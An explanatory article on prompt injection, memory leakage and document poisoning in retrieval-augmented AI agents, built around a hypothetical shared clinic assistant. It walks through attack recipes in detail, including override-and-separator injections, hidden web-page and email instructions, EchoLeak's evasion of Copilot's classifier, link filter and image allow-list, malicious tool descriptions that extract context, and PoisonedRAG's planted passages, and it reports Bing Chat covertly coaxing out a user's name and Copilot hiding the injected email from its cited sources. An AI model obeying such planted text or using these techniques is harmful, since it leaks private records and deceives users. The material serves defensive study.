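# Prompt injection, leaks from agent memory and polluted context in retrieval-augmented AI agents

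## What a retrieval-augmented agent reads, and who can write it

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that fetches stored or searched text before it responds and can also use software tools, for example to query a database or send an email. Developers build assistants this way because a language model alone can draw only on its training data and what the user types, and can only produce text. Part of the agent's input therefore comes from people who are neither its developer nor its user, and some of this input remains for later users. This creates three problems. Prompt injection is text written to override the instructions the agent should follow. Memory leakage is the disclosure of stored records to someone with no right to them. Context pollution is malicious, false or irrelevant text in the agent's input that makes its output worse.

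Suppose several medical clinics share an assistant that takes typed questions from doctors, nurses and receptionists. It can search an index of treatment guidelines, search the web, and read and send email. Its memory holds 200 past staff queries and the answers it gave. The clinics are invented, but the memory resembles the one in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), which gave 200 stored records to EHRAgent, an agent that writes and runs code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records.

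### From a question to an answer

The language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The context window is all the text the model gets for one response. The model itself keeps nothing from one response to the next, so anything that should influence the answer has to be in that window.

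The system prompt enters the context first. It holds the developer's standing instructions, such as a rule against emailing patient details outside the clinics. The user's message comes next. Most questions also require a passage from the guidelines, which the agent retrieves from a searchable collection called the document index. Software cuts each document into chunks, and a separate model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The user's question gets an embedding too. The retriever then searches the index for the question's approximate nearest neighbours and appends their text to the context (Dehghantanha, *SoK*, 2026).

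Top-k retrieval means returning the k stored items that score as most similar to the query. For a memory M of past queries $q_i$ and the agent's solutions $s_i$, *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* gives the rule as

$$E(q, M) = \{(q_i, s_i) \mid f(q, q_i) \text{ is in the top-}k\}$$

where q is the new query and f scores similarity. EHRAgent used edit distance, roughly the number of small changes that turn one string of text into another, and took the four closest records. A shopping agent in the same experiments compared embeddings by the angle between them (cosine similarity) and took three. The system prompt C, the retrieved records and the new query then go to the model end to end:

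$$\text{LLM}(C \,\|\, E(q, M) \,\|\, q) = s$$

Here ‖ stands for joining texts, and s is the solution the agent then executes. The old records act as worked examples, which is why clinics would want to pool them.

The function f only compares two pieces of text, so its value does not depend on whether the record is true, who wrote it, or whether the person asking is allowed to see it. If a doctor asks how to dose a blood thinner in kidney failure, and a nurse at another clinic asked nearly the same thing last month about a named patient, the nurse's query is an excellent match.

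Tools add further text. A tool is a function that the model can call by producing a request in a set format; the surrounding software runs it and puts the result into the context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action as a draw from the model's output given three things:

$$a_t \sim \text{LLM}(\cdot \mid p,\; Tr_{t-1},\; M_t)$$

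The user's prompt is p, the memory is $M_t$ (which here includes the system prompt), and $Tr_{t-1}$ is the trajectory, a growing record of every action so far and its result. In common designs, according to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results all go back into the same context as the user's request. If the clinic assistant opens ten web pages to answer one question, its context at the last step contains text by up to ten outside authors.

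### What survives the session

The context window ordinarily starts afresh with each session. A larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents still do not automatically carry over to future interactions (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). Long-term memory stores the facts, past conversations or procedures that do carry over.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on such stores, describe the process with two operations. The store starts empty, and after session t the memory system updates it:

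$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The symbol $\tau_t$ stands for the whole session: the request, each action, each tool result and the final response. U is whatever the system does to turn that session into memories. Some systems extract single facts, some link notes to one another, and some build a graph of people, things and relations, so U has no fixed form. Before the next session the system reads the store:

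$$c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the new request and ρ is the retrieval procedure, of which top-k is a simple case. The software joins the retrieved text $c_{t+1}$ to the request before the model starts work. Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$c_{t+1} = \rho(U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),\, x_{t+1})$$

Tool results are part of $\tau_t$, so a sentence from a web page the assistant opened on Monday can be part of its input on Thursday, in a session where nobody opened that page. The sentence may also have changed by then. Lin and colleagues mention that a summariser authorised to edit the store can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

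When many people use the same store, it matters who is writing and who is reading. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the user's identity in both operations. The write step takes the current user, the request, the answer and the actions as inputs, and the read step takes the user and the new request. A real system can ignore the user's identity, and the top-k rule above doesn't take it as an input.

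### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the system prompt, the nurse's question, a guideline passage, a stranger's email and a record from another clinic as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model forces it to treat some of these as commands and the rest as data.

Older technologies had similar faults, and engineers fixed them by separating data from commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to one in the telephone network, where control signals once shared a channel with the voice, so whistling into the phone could work as a command. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the user's input in a form that the database engine can never interpret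 as an instruction.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be cured the way SQL injection was. A database engine is designed to handle commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so every defence has to impose that distinction on a technology that does not make it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that an outsider can talk into using them. He infers that designers should limit what the deputy can do, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

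Developers use special markers to show a chat model where the system prompt, the user's turn or a tool result begins, and they train the model to treat these parts differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Early measurements also suggested this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of how well models separate the two, and no model it tested scored high.

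Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in the models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of each role and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which markers enclosed a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. The passages containing the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% for the "reasoning" role with the correct markers in place, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers. The style of the text, which anyone can imitate, produced the same internal signal as the marker and overrode the marker when the two conflicted.

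The signal also correlated with what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The correlation could have another cause, but a second experiment makes this less likely. Forged reasoning worked 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers rephrased it to keep the argument and remove the model's characteristic phrasing.

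Markers still influence the model, so attackers have a reason to forge them. A marker usually has its own reserved token in the model's vocabulary. When a web page contains the same characters, the tokenizer (the program that converts text to tokens) may produce either that reserved token or several ordinary ones, and the two look identical in the logs. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two encodings on InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. Because splitting a marker also lengthens the input, they added the same number of tokens to the comparison prompts. Attack success rates were 39 to 66 percentage points lower with ordinary tokens than with the reserved token on three of four families of downloadable models. On the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, the difference was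 only 8 points because its reasoning step picked up the forged turn from the text alone. Suppressing that step increased the difference to 50 points.

This seems slightly at odds with the finding that style outweighs markers, but the two groups tested different attacks on different models, so the results need not conflict. Both have much the same implication for the clinics. Whether a model treats a sentence in an email as a command depends on associations it learned in training, and the sender can supply both the style and the markers. Operators can use the tokenizer to remove forged markers, and this is worth doing, but the standard setting misses the markers around tool results in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined. Those 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

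### Who can write each part

If the model cannot reliably tell its sources apart, it matters a great deal who controls each one.

| Part of the context | Who can write it | Who may see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer or operator | The operator; users are not meant to | Until the operator changes it |
| User message | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | That user, and anyone who shares the session or account | The session, unless memory keeps a copy |
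| Indexed documents | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Anyone whose search returns the passage, unless the retriever checks permissions | Until someone removes them from the index |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the web page or service; for email, any sender | The user for whom the agent called the tool | The session, unless memory keeps a copy |
| The user's own long-term memory | The memory system, from that user's messages and whatever the agent read for them | The same user, in later sessions | Until the system deletes or evicts it |
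| Shared long-term memory | The memory system, from every user's sessions | Any user whose request resembles the record, unless the retriever checks identity | The same, and deletion may not work for everyone |

The column on who may see each part partly describes intended access, which may differ from actual access. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that direct messages to the agent OpenClaw may share one main session unless someone configures stronger isolation, so senders may assume more privacy than they have. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that in memories with several users, deletion and access controls did not always remove or restrict information consistently across users.

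Memory also preserves text that would otherwise be short-lived. That text can enter memory through a user's explicit request, an automatic summary, an observation of the environment or another agent's notes. An outsider who cannot log in to the clinics' system can still send an email, and a memory system that summarises the inbox may store what the email says.

Ordinary software keeps a record of who may access what. Siu and colleagues draw it as a graph that links user A to user A's calendar but not to user B's. The context window has no such links, so code around the model has to check access, for instance by labeling each text by how trusted and how secret it is and controlling where it may go.

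### What can go wrong, and for whom

A threat model states who might attack, what they can read or write, and what must be protected. Security engineers usually divide what must be protected into integrity, confidentiality and availability. For an agent, integrity means that its answers, actions and stored records follow from what authorised people asked for and entered. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, and availability means that legitimate users can get the service and their records when they need them. Vassilev's 2025 slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list the corresponding attacks as integrity violations, privacy compromise and availability breakdown. Defences can also harm these properties. For example, a filter that discards too many memories makes legitimate ones unavailable.

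The clinics' possible attackers differ mostly in what they can write. A stranger can publish a web page or send an email without using the assistant; Dehghantanha calls this attacker a malicious content provider. A receptionist with an ordinary login can only type questions, which is all the attacker in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* can do. A supplier might be able to add a document to the guideline index. There may also be no attacker, a case that threat models tend to leave out.

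The same instruction to delete a file could be a user's request or an attack from a stranger's web page, so wording alone does not determine whether a text is an attack. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In direct prompt injection, the instructions come from the user, who is authorised, but conflict with higher-ranking ones such as the system prompt.

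In the clinics, prompt injection could begin when the assistant checks a drug interaction and opens a web page containing hidden instructions to email its retrieved records to an outside address. A leak could begin when a receptionist asks about earlier queries and the assistant returns one that names another clinic's patient. An outdated dosing guideline is enough to pollute the context if nobody has removed it from the index and it closely matches a doctor's question.

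One event can fall under more than one heading. The injected web page breaks integrity when the assistant obeys it and confidentiality when the assistant sends the email. Pooled memory can corrupt an answer without disclosing anything. Yang and colleagues, who studied shared agents with no attacker present, give an example in which one user tells the agent that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the definition, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong count of patients.

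## Prompt injection by users, then through retrieved pages (from 2022)

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety start-up in Pittsburgh, privately reported to OpenAI that text from a user could override a developer's instructions to its language model GPT-3. Cefalu called this flaw command injection. That month a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 had an equivalent of SQL injection, using the words "prompt-injection attack". The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the name "prompt injection" and popularised it in September.

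For these services, a developer wrote a prompt, such as an instruction to correct the grammar of the text that followed. The software pasted the user's text below the prompt and displayed the model's output. The services had no search, memory or tools, so an attacker could enter text only through the text box.

### Hijacking and leaking the developer's prompt

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They studied attacks with two aims. Goal hijacking makes the application print a string the attacker chose instead of doing its task. Prompt leaking makes it print the developer's prompt, which may contain business rules the developer wants to keep private. They built test applications from 35 prompts on OpenAI's examples page and put the attack where the user's text would go. To measure how often each variant succeeded, they used software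 to assemble the attacks from interchangeable parts: an instruction to disregard the earlier text, a run of separator characters, and the string to print.

Their best hijacking attack with a hostile target string worked 58.6% of the time, or for roughly 20 of the 35 applications. Separators raised the success rate from 43.6% with none to 58.6% with ten characters, though the rate was slightly lower with twenty. Presumably a row of punctuation makes the developer's instructions look finished, so the model treats what follows as new instructions. Attacks with a harmless target string succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 49.3% for two strings expressing hatred or violence towards humans. The model's tendency to avoid offensive text therefore gave some protection against attackers who wanted such text, but not against someone who wants a shop's chatbot to print a false price.

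Prompt leaking was harder, and success depended heavily on how the request was worded. A plain request to print the instructions succeeded 2.9% of the time. Presenting the request as a spelling check raised this to 12.1%, and adding the word "instead" raised it to 23.6%. The developer's prompts were the same throughout, so someone who tested only the first wording would have underestimated the risk by a factor of eight.

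Perez and Ribeiro also concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, but their evidence is somewhat thin. They tested five versions of GPT-3, all from one company. Hijacking succeeded 13.8% of the time on the weakest version and 58.6% on the newest, but the rates for the three in between ranged from 23.8% to 30.5% and did not rise steadily, so most of the trend comes from the jump to the newest version. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following an attacker's.

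### How injection differs from jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, defines prompt injection as overriding a prompt's original instructions with special user input, and jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. This definition of jailbreaking is broad enough to cover most injections too.

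Willison's distinction is easier to apply. Jailbreaking gets past a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Injection exploits the model's inability to tell the developer's instructions from other people's text. If a model has no developer's prompt to override, persuading it to explain how to build a weapon is only a jailbreak. Getting a grammar corrector to print "hello" on command is an injection, even though "hello" breaks no safety rule. One attack can do both, and people still mix up the terms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, lists a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT among its examples of prompt injection.

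Training a model to refuse harmful content doesn't defend against injected requests that are harmless in themselves and wrong only because of who made them.

### When a user could harm only their own chat

Direct injection at first looked like a minor problem. In the applications that Perez and Ribeiro tested, an attacker who hijacked the output saw the result on their own screen. Prompt leaking did harm the developer. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. The leak embarrassed Microsoft but did not harm other users.

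That reassurance holds only while the application has nothing to expose except the developer's prompt and the attacker's own text. The technique is the same as in 2022, but applications like the clinics' assistant let an attacker reach far more. If a receptionist's typed request can make the assistant search a memory pooled from every clinic, or send email from the clinics' account, the people harmed may be patients who have never used it. Researchers started measuring in 2024 how well users could extract stored records with such requests.

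Another assumption was that the person typing was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit in which a website adds a prompt to any text that a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT with a question, they deliver someone else's attack. The paper's main contribution was to extend this to attacks in which the user doesn't have to paste anything.

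### Instructions planted in pages and emails

Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in February 2023, just as companies were connecting chatbots to search engines and email.

An attacker first plants instructions where the application is likely to read them. The attacker can email them to the victim, or put them in a web page or social media post and use search engine optimisation to raise its ranking. The attacker can also hide the instructions from people, for instance in a comment in the page's code, or plant only a short instruction for the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

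The second step is retrieval, which the victim normally triggers by asking an ordinary question. The application finds the page and puts its text into the context window, where the model may treat the planted text as an instruction. If it does, the attacker controls the rest of the response and any tools the model can call. Many of the attacks end by sending information back to the attacker.

Greshake and colleagues tested this on a chat application they built and on Bing Chat. Their application used GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with simulated tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, so the researchers hid their instructions in pages on their own computer instead of publishing pages that might have affected other people.

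In one Bing Chat test, the planted text instructed the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. It suggested no tactics, so the model came up with the conversation itself. A researcher played a journalist and asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans, what kind of work they did, and whether they wrote under a pen name. After the user shared an article and a name, the chatbot offered a link to a supposedly exclusive community, with the name encoded in the address.

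In another demonstration, Bing Chat told users they had won a gift card and sent them to a page to "verify" their account. The simulated email assistant forwarded the malicious message to everyone in the address book, whose own assistants might then do the same, which makes the prompt a kind of computer worm. An injection could also make the test application fetch new instructions from the attacker's server before each reply, or save the injection in its notes and so reinfect itself in a new session. Reinfection through saved notes later became a research subject of its own. Other planted prompts produced false summaries of search results.

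At the time, Bing Chat had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt. The same kind of prompt took effect when it was inside a retrieved page, presumably because the filter checked only the user's messages.

These results prove that the attack is possible, but not how often it works, because Greshake and colleagues gave examples rather than success rates. Their test application received prepared content, so the tests didn't show whether a real search engine would have found the attacker's page. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, was fairly resistant. Injections hidden in software packages could influence it, but they were much less effective inside larger projects, where the tool had more text to choose from.

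### How the data gets out

An attacker who has planted an instruction usually can't see the victim's screen, so they need another way to receive the stolen data. Web addresses are convenient because they can carry data as well as a location. If an agent appends a patient's name to the address of a page on the attacker's server, the server's log will record the name when anything requests that address, even if the page doesn't exist.

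| Way out | What carries the data | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The address behind the link | The user clicks it |
| Image in the answer | The address of the image | The browser loads the image, normally without a click |
| Search or page fetch | The search terms or the address | The agent calls the tool |
| Email or chat message | The text of the message | The agent sends it |
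| Argument to a tool | The values the agent fills in | The agent calls a tool that an outsider controls |

As the table shows, and as Greshake and colleagues pointed out, a search or fetch request also sends information out, so these abilities are less safe than they look. Removing the clinic assistant's permission to send email would therefore leave most of these routes open.

### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

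Demonstrations can't show whether one agent is safer than another. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers have since used widely for such comparisons. It simulates a few settings where an agent might work, including an office with email and a calendar, a bank account and a travel-booking service. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

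Each security case in AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to summarise an email, while the attacker wants a payment sent to their own account. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text into data that a tool will return during the user's task. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank account or mailbox to see what happened. This avoids relying on a second language model as a judge, which could also fall for the injection.

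The benchmark produces three figures. Utility without an attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes in normal conditions. Utility under attack is the share it completes when the planted text is present, without doing what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The figures need to be read together because an agent that does nothing, or is too incompetent to make the fraudulent payment, has an attack success rate of zero. This was a practical concern in 2024, when the best models failed many of the tasks even without an attack, and the attacks known at the time met some but not all of their goals. An agent that gets better at its own tasks can also get better at carrying out the attacker's. The attack success rate is also specific to the attack tested. A small change of wording can raise it, as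 with the spelling-check trick in 2022, and attackers who know which defence they face can tailor their attacks to it in ways that a fixed test does not.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

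The attack followed the pattern from 2023, but Copilot had several protections that the attackers had to get past one at a time.

Microsoft ran incoming content through a classifier trained to catch injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as though its instructions were for the employee who received it, never mentioning an AI or an assistant, and the classifier let it through. Such an email is hard for any filter to catch because work email is full of instructions to the reader.

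Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Retrieval compares embeddings, so a short email on one subject would match only a narrow range of questions. The researchers wrote a very long email, expecting the retrieval software to split it into chunks. They gave each section a heading on a subject that employees often ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions underneath. Ravia calls this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers did not know how Copilot's retriever worked internally, but in their tests it returned the email for questions on various topics.

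Once in the context, the email directed the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it checked for the usual link notation and missed an alternative that puts the address on a separate line. At this point, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

To remove the need for a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, since browsers load images automatically. Copilot's web page allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But the list included Microsoft's own services, some of which would fetch an outside address on request. A route through SharePoint required the employee to accept an invitation, but one through Microsoft Teams did not. With Teams, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft address,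 and Microsoft's server passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left the email out of the sources it cited. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation": text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. The protections looked for suspicious wording, links and unapproved domains, and the researchers found a gap in each. None addressed the scope violation directly.

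### How serious EchoLeak was

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes Microsoft's official record of the flaw. Microsoft describes it as AI command injection, which is close to Cefalu's name for the problem three years earlier, and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it at 7.5. Both organizations assumed that the attacker needs no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. Their scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the flaw as crossing from one security domain into another.

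There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponised" to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production system. That word seems too strong for a proof of concept that its discoverers reported privately. Ravia claims more specifically that EchoLeak was the first such attack able to steal more than very limited data without the user pointing the chatbot at a malicious page. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, so it had a commercial reason to stress the novelty, although Microsoft's own score suggests that the danger was real.

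After this route was closed, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record from June, described another command injection in Copilot that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Google also expects the problem to persist for its own assistant. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

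### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025) didn't find EchoLeak very surprising. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, his short comment on Ravia's post of the same title, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A system is open to this kind of theft whenever it has access to private data, is exposed to text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

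Copilot met all of these conditions. It could read the employee's files, it retrieved email from strangers, and its answers could contain images that the browser would load. The clinics' assistant also meets them, because it stores patient queries, searches the web and can send email. A developer can apply this test to a design before building anything, without knowing which model the assistant will use or how well that model resists injection. The developer can then try to remove one of the conditions instead of trying to recognise every malicious sentence.

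It can be difficult to tell whether a condition is really absent. Microsoft had tried to stop data from leaving by removing external links and restricting images to approved domains. But an approved service would forward requests to unapproved addresses, so an attacker could still send data out.

The rule is about data theft, but an injection can do damage without stealing anything. A page that makes an assistant delete files needs only untrusted text and a tool that can delete them, and a page that makes it misreport a drug interaction needs no tool. Direct injection also fits the rule, though slightly oddly. When a receptionist extracts another clinic's records, the receptionist is the source of the untrusted text, and the records leave through the assistant's normal reply.

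### Tool descriptions as an attack

Tools can also supply the untrusted text. To choose between tools, an agent needs each tool's name and description in its context, and the tool's author writes both. Many users now install tools from public platforms, where anyone can publish one.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studied how a malicious tool could steal what is in an agent's context, such as the user's request or the earlier conversation. A tool normally receives only its arguments, the values that the agent fills in when calling it. Theft therefore requires the agent to pick the malicious tool and copy the context into the arguments, and the tool's code to send those arguments to the attacker. The paper worked on the copying step, after earlier attacks had dealt with getting the tool picked and sending the data.

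They trained a language model to write the tool's name and description, and showed each resulting tool to an agent working for a simulated user. An attempt scored zero if the agent ignored the tool, and otherwise scored higher the more of the context appeared in the arguments. The training used 800 simulated users with tasks in areas such as medicine, travel and finance. The best descriptions presented the tool as a standard step in the work and the private information as something it needed to function correctly, rather than ordering the agent to hand anything over.

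To measure how much of a text leaked, Jia and colleagues compared the original context C with the arguments A:

$$\text{EDS}(A, C) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(A, C)}{\max(|A|, |C|)}$$

Lev is the edit distance, counted in tokens, and the bars give each text's length. A perfect copy scores 1. If the agent copies all but the last ten tokens of a 100-token conversation, Lev is 10 and the score is 0.9.

In tests on 200 new simulated users, the agent picked the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request, and the copies scored 0.99 on average. When the target was the conversation history, it picked the tool for 89%, with an average score of 0.85. When the target was the list of the user's other tools, which can reveal a person's employer or interests, the agent picked the malicious tool for 86% and leaked an average of 65% of the real tool names.

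Getting a tool selected is evidently not enough to extract a long text accurately. ToolHijacker, an older attack designed only to get a tool selected, succeeded 85% of the time when the target was the user's request, not far below the new attack, but its copies scored 0.74. The gap was larger for the conversation history, where ToolHijacker's copies scored 0.54 against the new attack's 0.85.

These percentages assume the user has already installed the malicious tool, so they don't measure how often people install such tools. The agent also had only three to five harmless tools to choose from. The main test used synthetic conversations and the same underlying model, Qwen-3-8B, that the attack had trained against. Jia and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective with other models and with users quite unlike the simulated ones, and that the defences they tried were insufficient.

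A malicious tool meets two of Willison's conditions by itself, because its description is untrusted text and its arguments can carry data out. The only other condition is private data, which the user who installs the tool supplies. ContextLeak also avoids notice much as EchoLeak did. EchoLeak's email read like a message to an employee, and ContextLeak's tool description reads like documentation, so a filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI will find none in either.

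### Injections on the open web

By 2026 there was some direct evidence of what people were planting in web pages. Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for known injection patterns. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the archive provides two to three billion pages a month, and that the security company Forcepoint published its own real-world evidence in the same week.

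Most matches were not attacks. Google found that many were research papers, educational blog posts and security articles, which tend to quote examples of prompt injection. The teams used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious instructions.

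The malicious injections were mostly crude. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the computer, but Google thought such a simple injection was unlikely to succeed. Its researchers mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and who had not adopted the more advanced methods in recent research. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the figure that drew the most attention, a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast growth for three months, but without the starting level, it could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000.

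Other people also sought small advantages in 2025. Some researchers hid requests for a favourable verdict from AI reviewers in their academic papers, and some job applicants put white text on a white background in their CVs to do better in automated screening. Neither group had to break into anything, because they were submitting their own documents in the normal way. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, likewise count site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as adversaries, among those who can embed instructions in web pages.

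Google's search of Common Crawl for known patterns probably gives a fair idea of crude injections on ordinary websites, but it would miss much of the rest. The teams left social media for a separate study, although they knew of injections there, and their search can't find wording that nobody has catalogued. It would also miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which avoids the usual phrases, and Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes.

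## Retrieved documents that mislead or distract (from 2023)

Developers added retrieval to language models largely because models sometimes invent facts, and a retrieved passage gives them something to answer from. This works well when the passage is true and relevant, but when it isn't, the model may repeat the mistake. Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza, an error that *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) traces to unreliable web pages.

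A filter can at least look for instructions in a document, but a false statement about a drug dose contains no instruction and looks much like a true one. Even an accurate passage can lead to a wrong answer if it is about a slightly different drug.

### Two conditions for a planted document

Document poisoning means planting documents in an index so that chosen questions receive the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out two conditions that a planted text P has to meet. The retrieval condition is that P is among the k passages the retriever returns for the target question Q. The generation condition is that a model reading P gives the attacker's answer R. In symbols,

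$$P \in E(Q;\, D \cup \Gamma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{LLM}(Q, P) = R$$

where D is the original index, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E returns the top k. The second condition considers P on its own. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if P alone produces the false answer, it will probably also do so alongside other passages.

The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would match the question perfectly but contain no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote the part for generation, a passage of about 30 words that states the false answer as fact. They then asked the model the question with only this passage as context, and requested another passage if the model didn't give the false answer. On average this took fewer than three attempts. For the retrieval part, they used the target question itself.

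This attacker can't read the index, query the model or inspect the retriever, and only has to guess a question and add some text. Zou and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can adjust the wording to raise the similarity score, and it did about as well.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. For each question, the researchers planted five texts in an index that already held 2.7 million to 8.8 million. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

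Zou and colleagues also planted texts that met only one of the conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction naming the question and the attacker's answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

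The false passage worked fairly well without the question, because it was on the right subject and the retriever often still found it. On HotpotQA, it worked every time.

Five planted texts among millions could be enough because the retriever ranks the entire index, but the model in these tests read only five passages, the same number the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, the model therefore usually saw no genuine passage, and little besides its own training contradicted the planted texts. When the software retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them written by the attacker, success on HotpotQA dropped to 41%. That is a large drop, but 41% is still high for a claim that most of the context does not support.

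An agent that searched in several steps, reasoning between them, was also harder to fool. It gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO. Presumably this is partly because an agent words its own searches, which match the planted question less closely.

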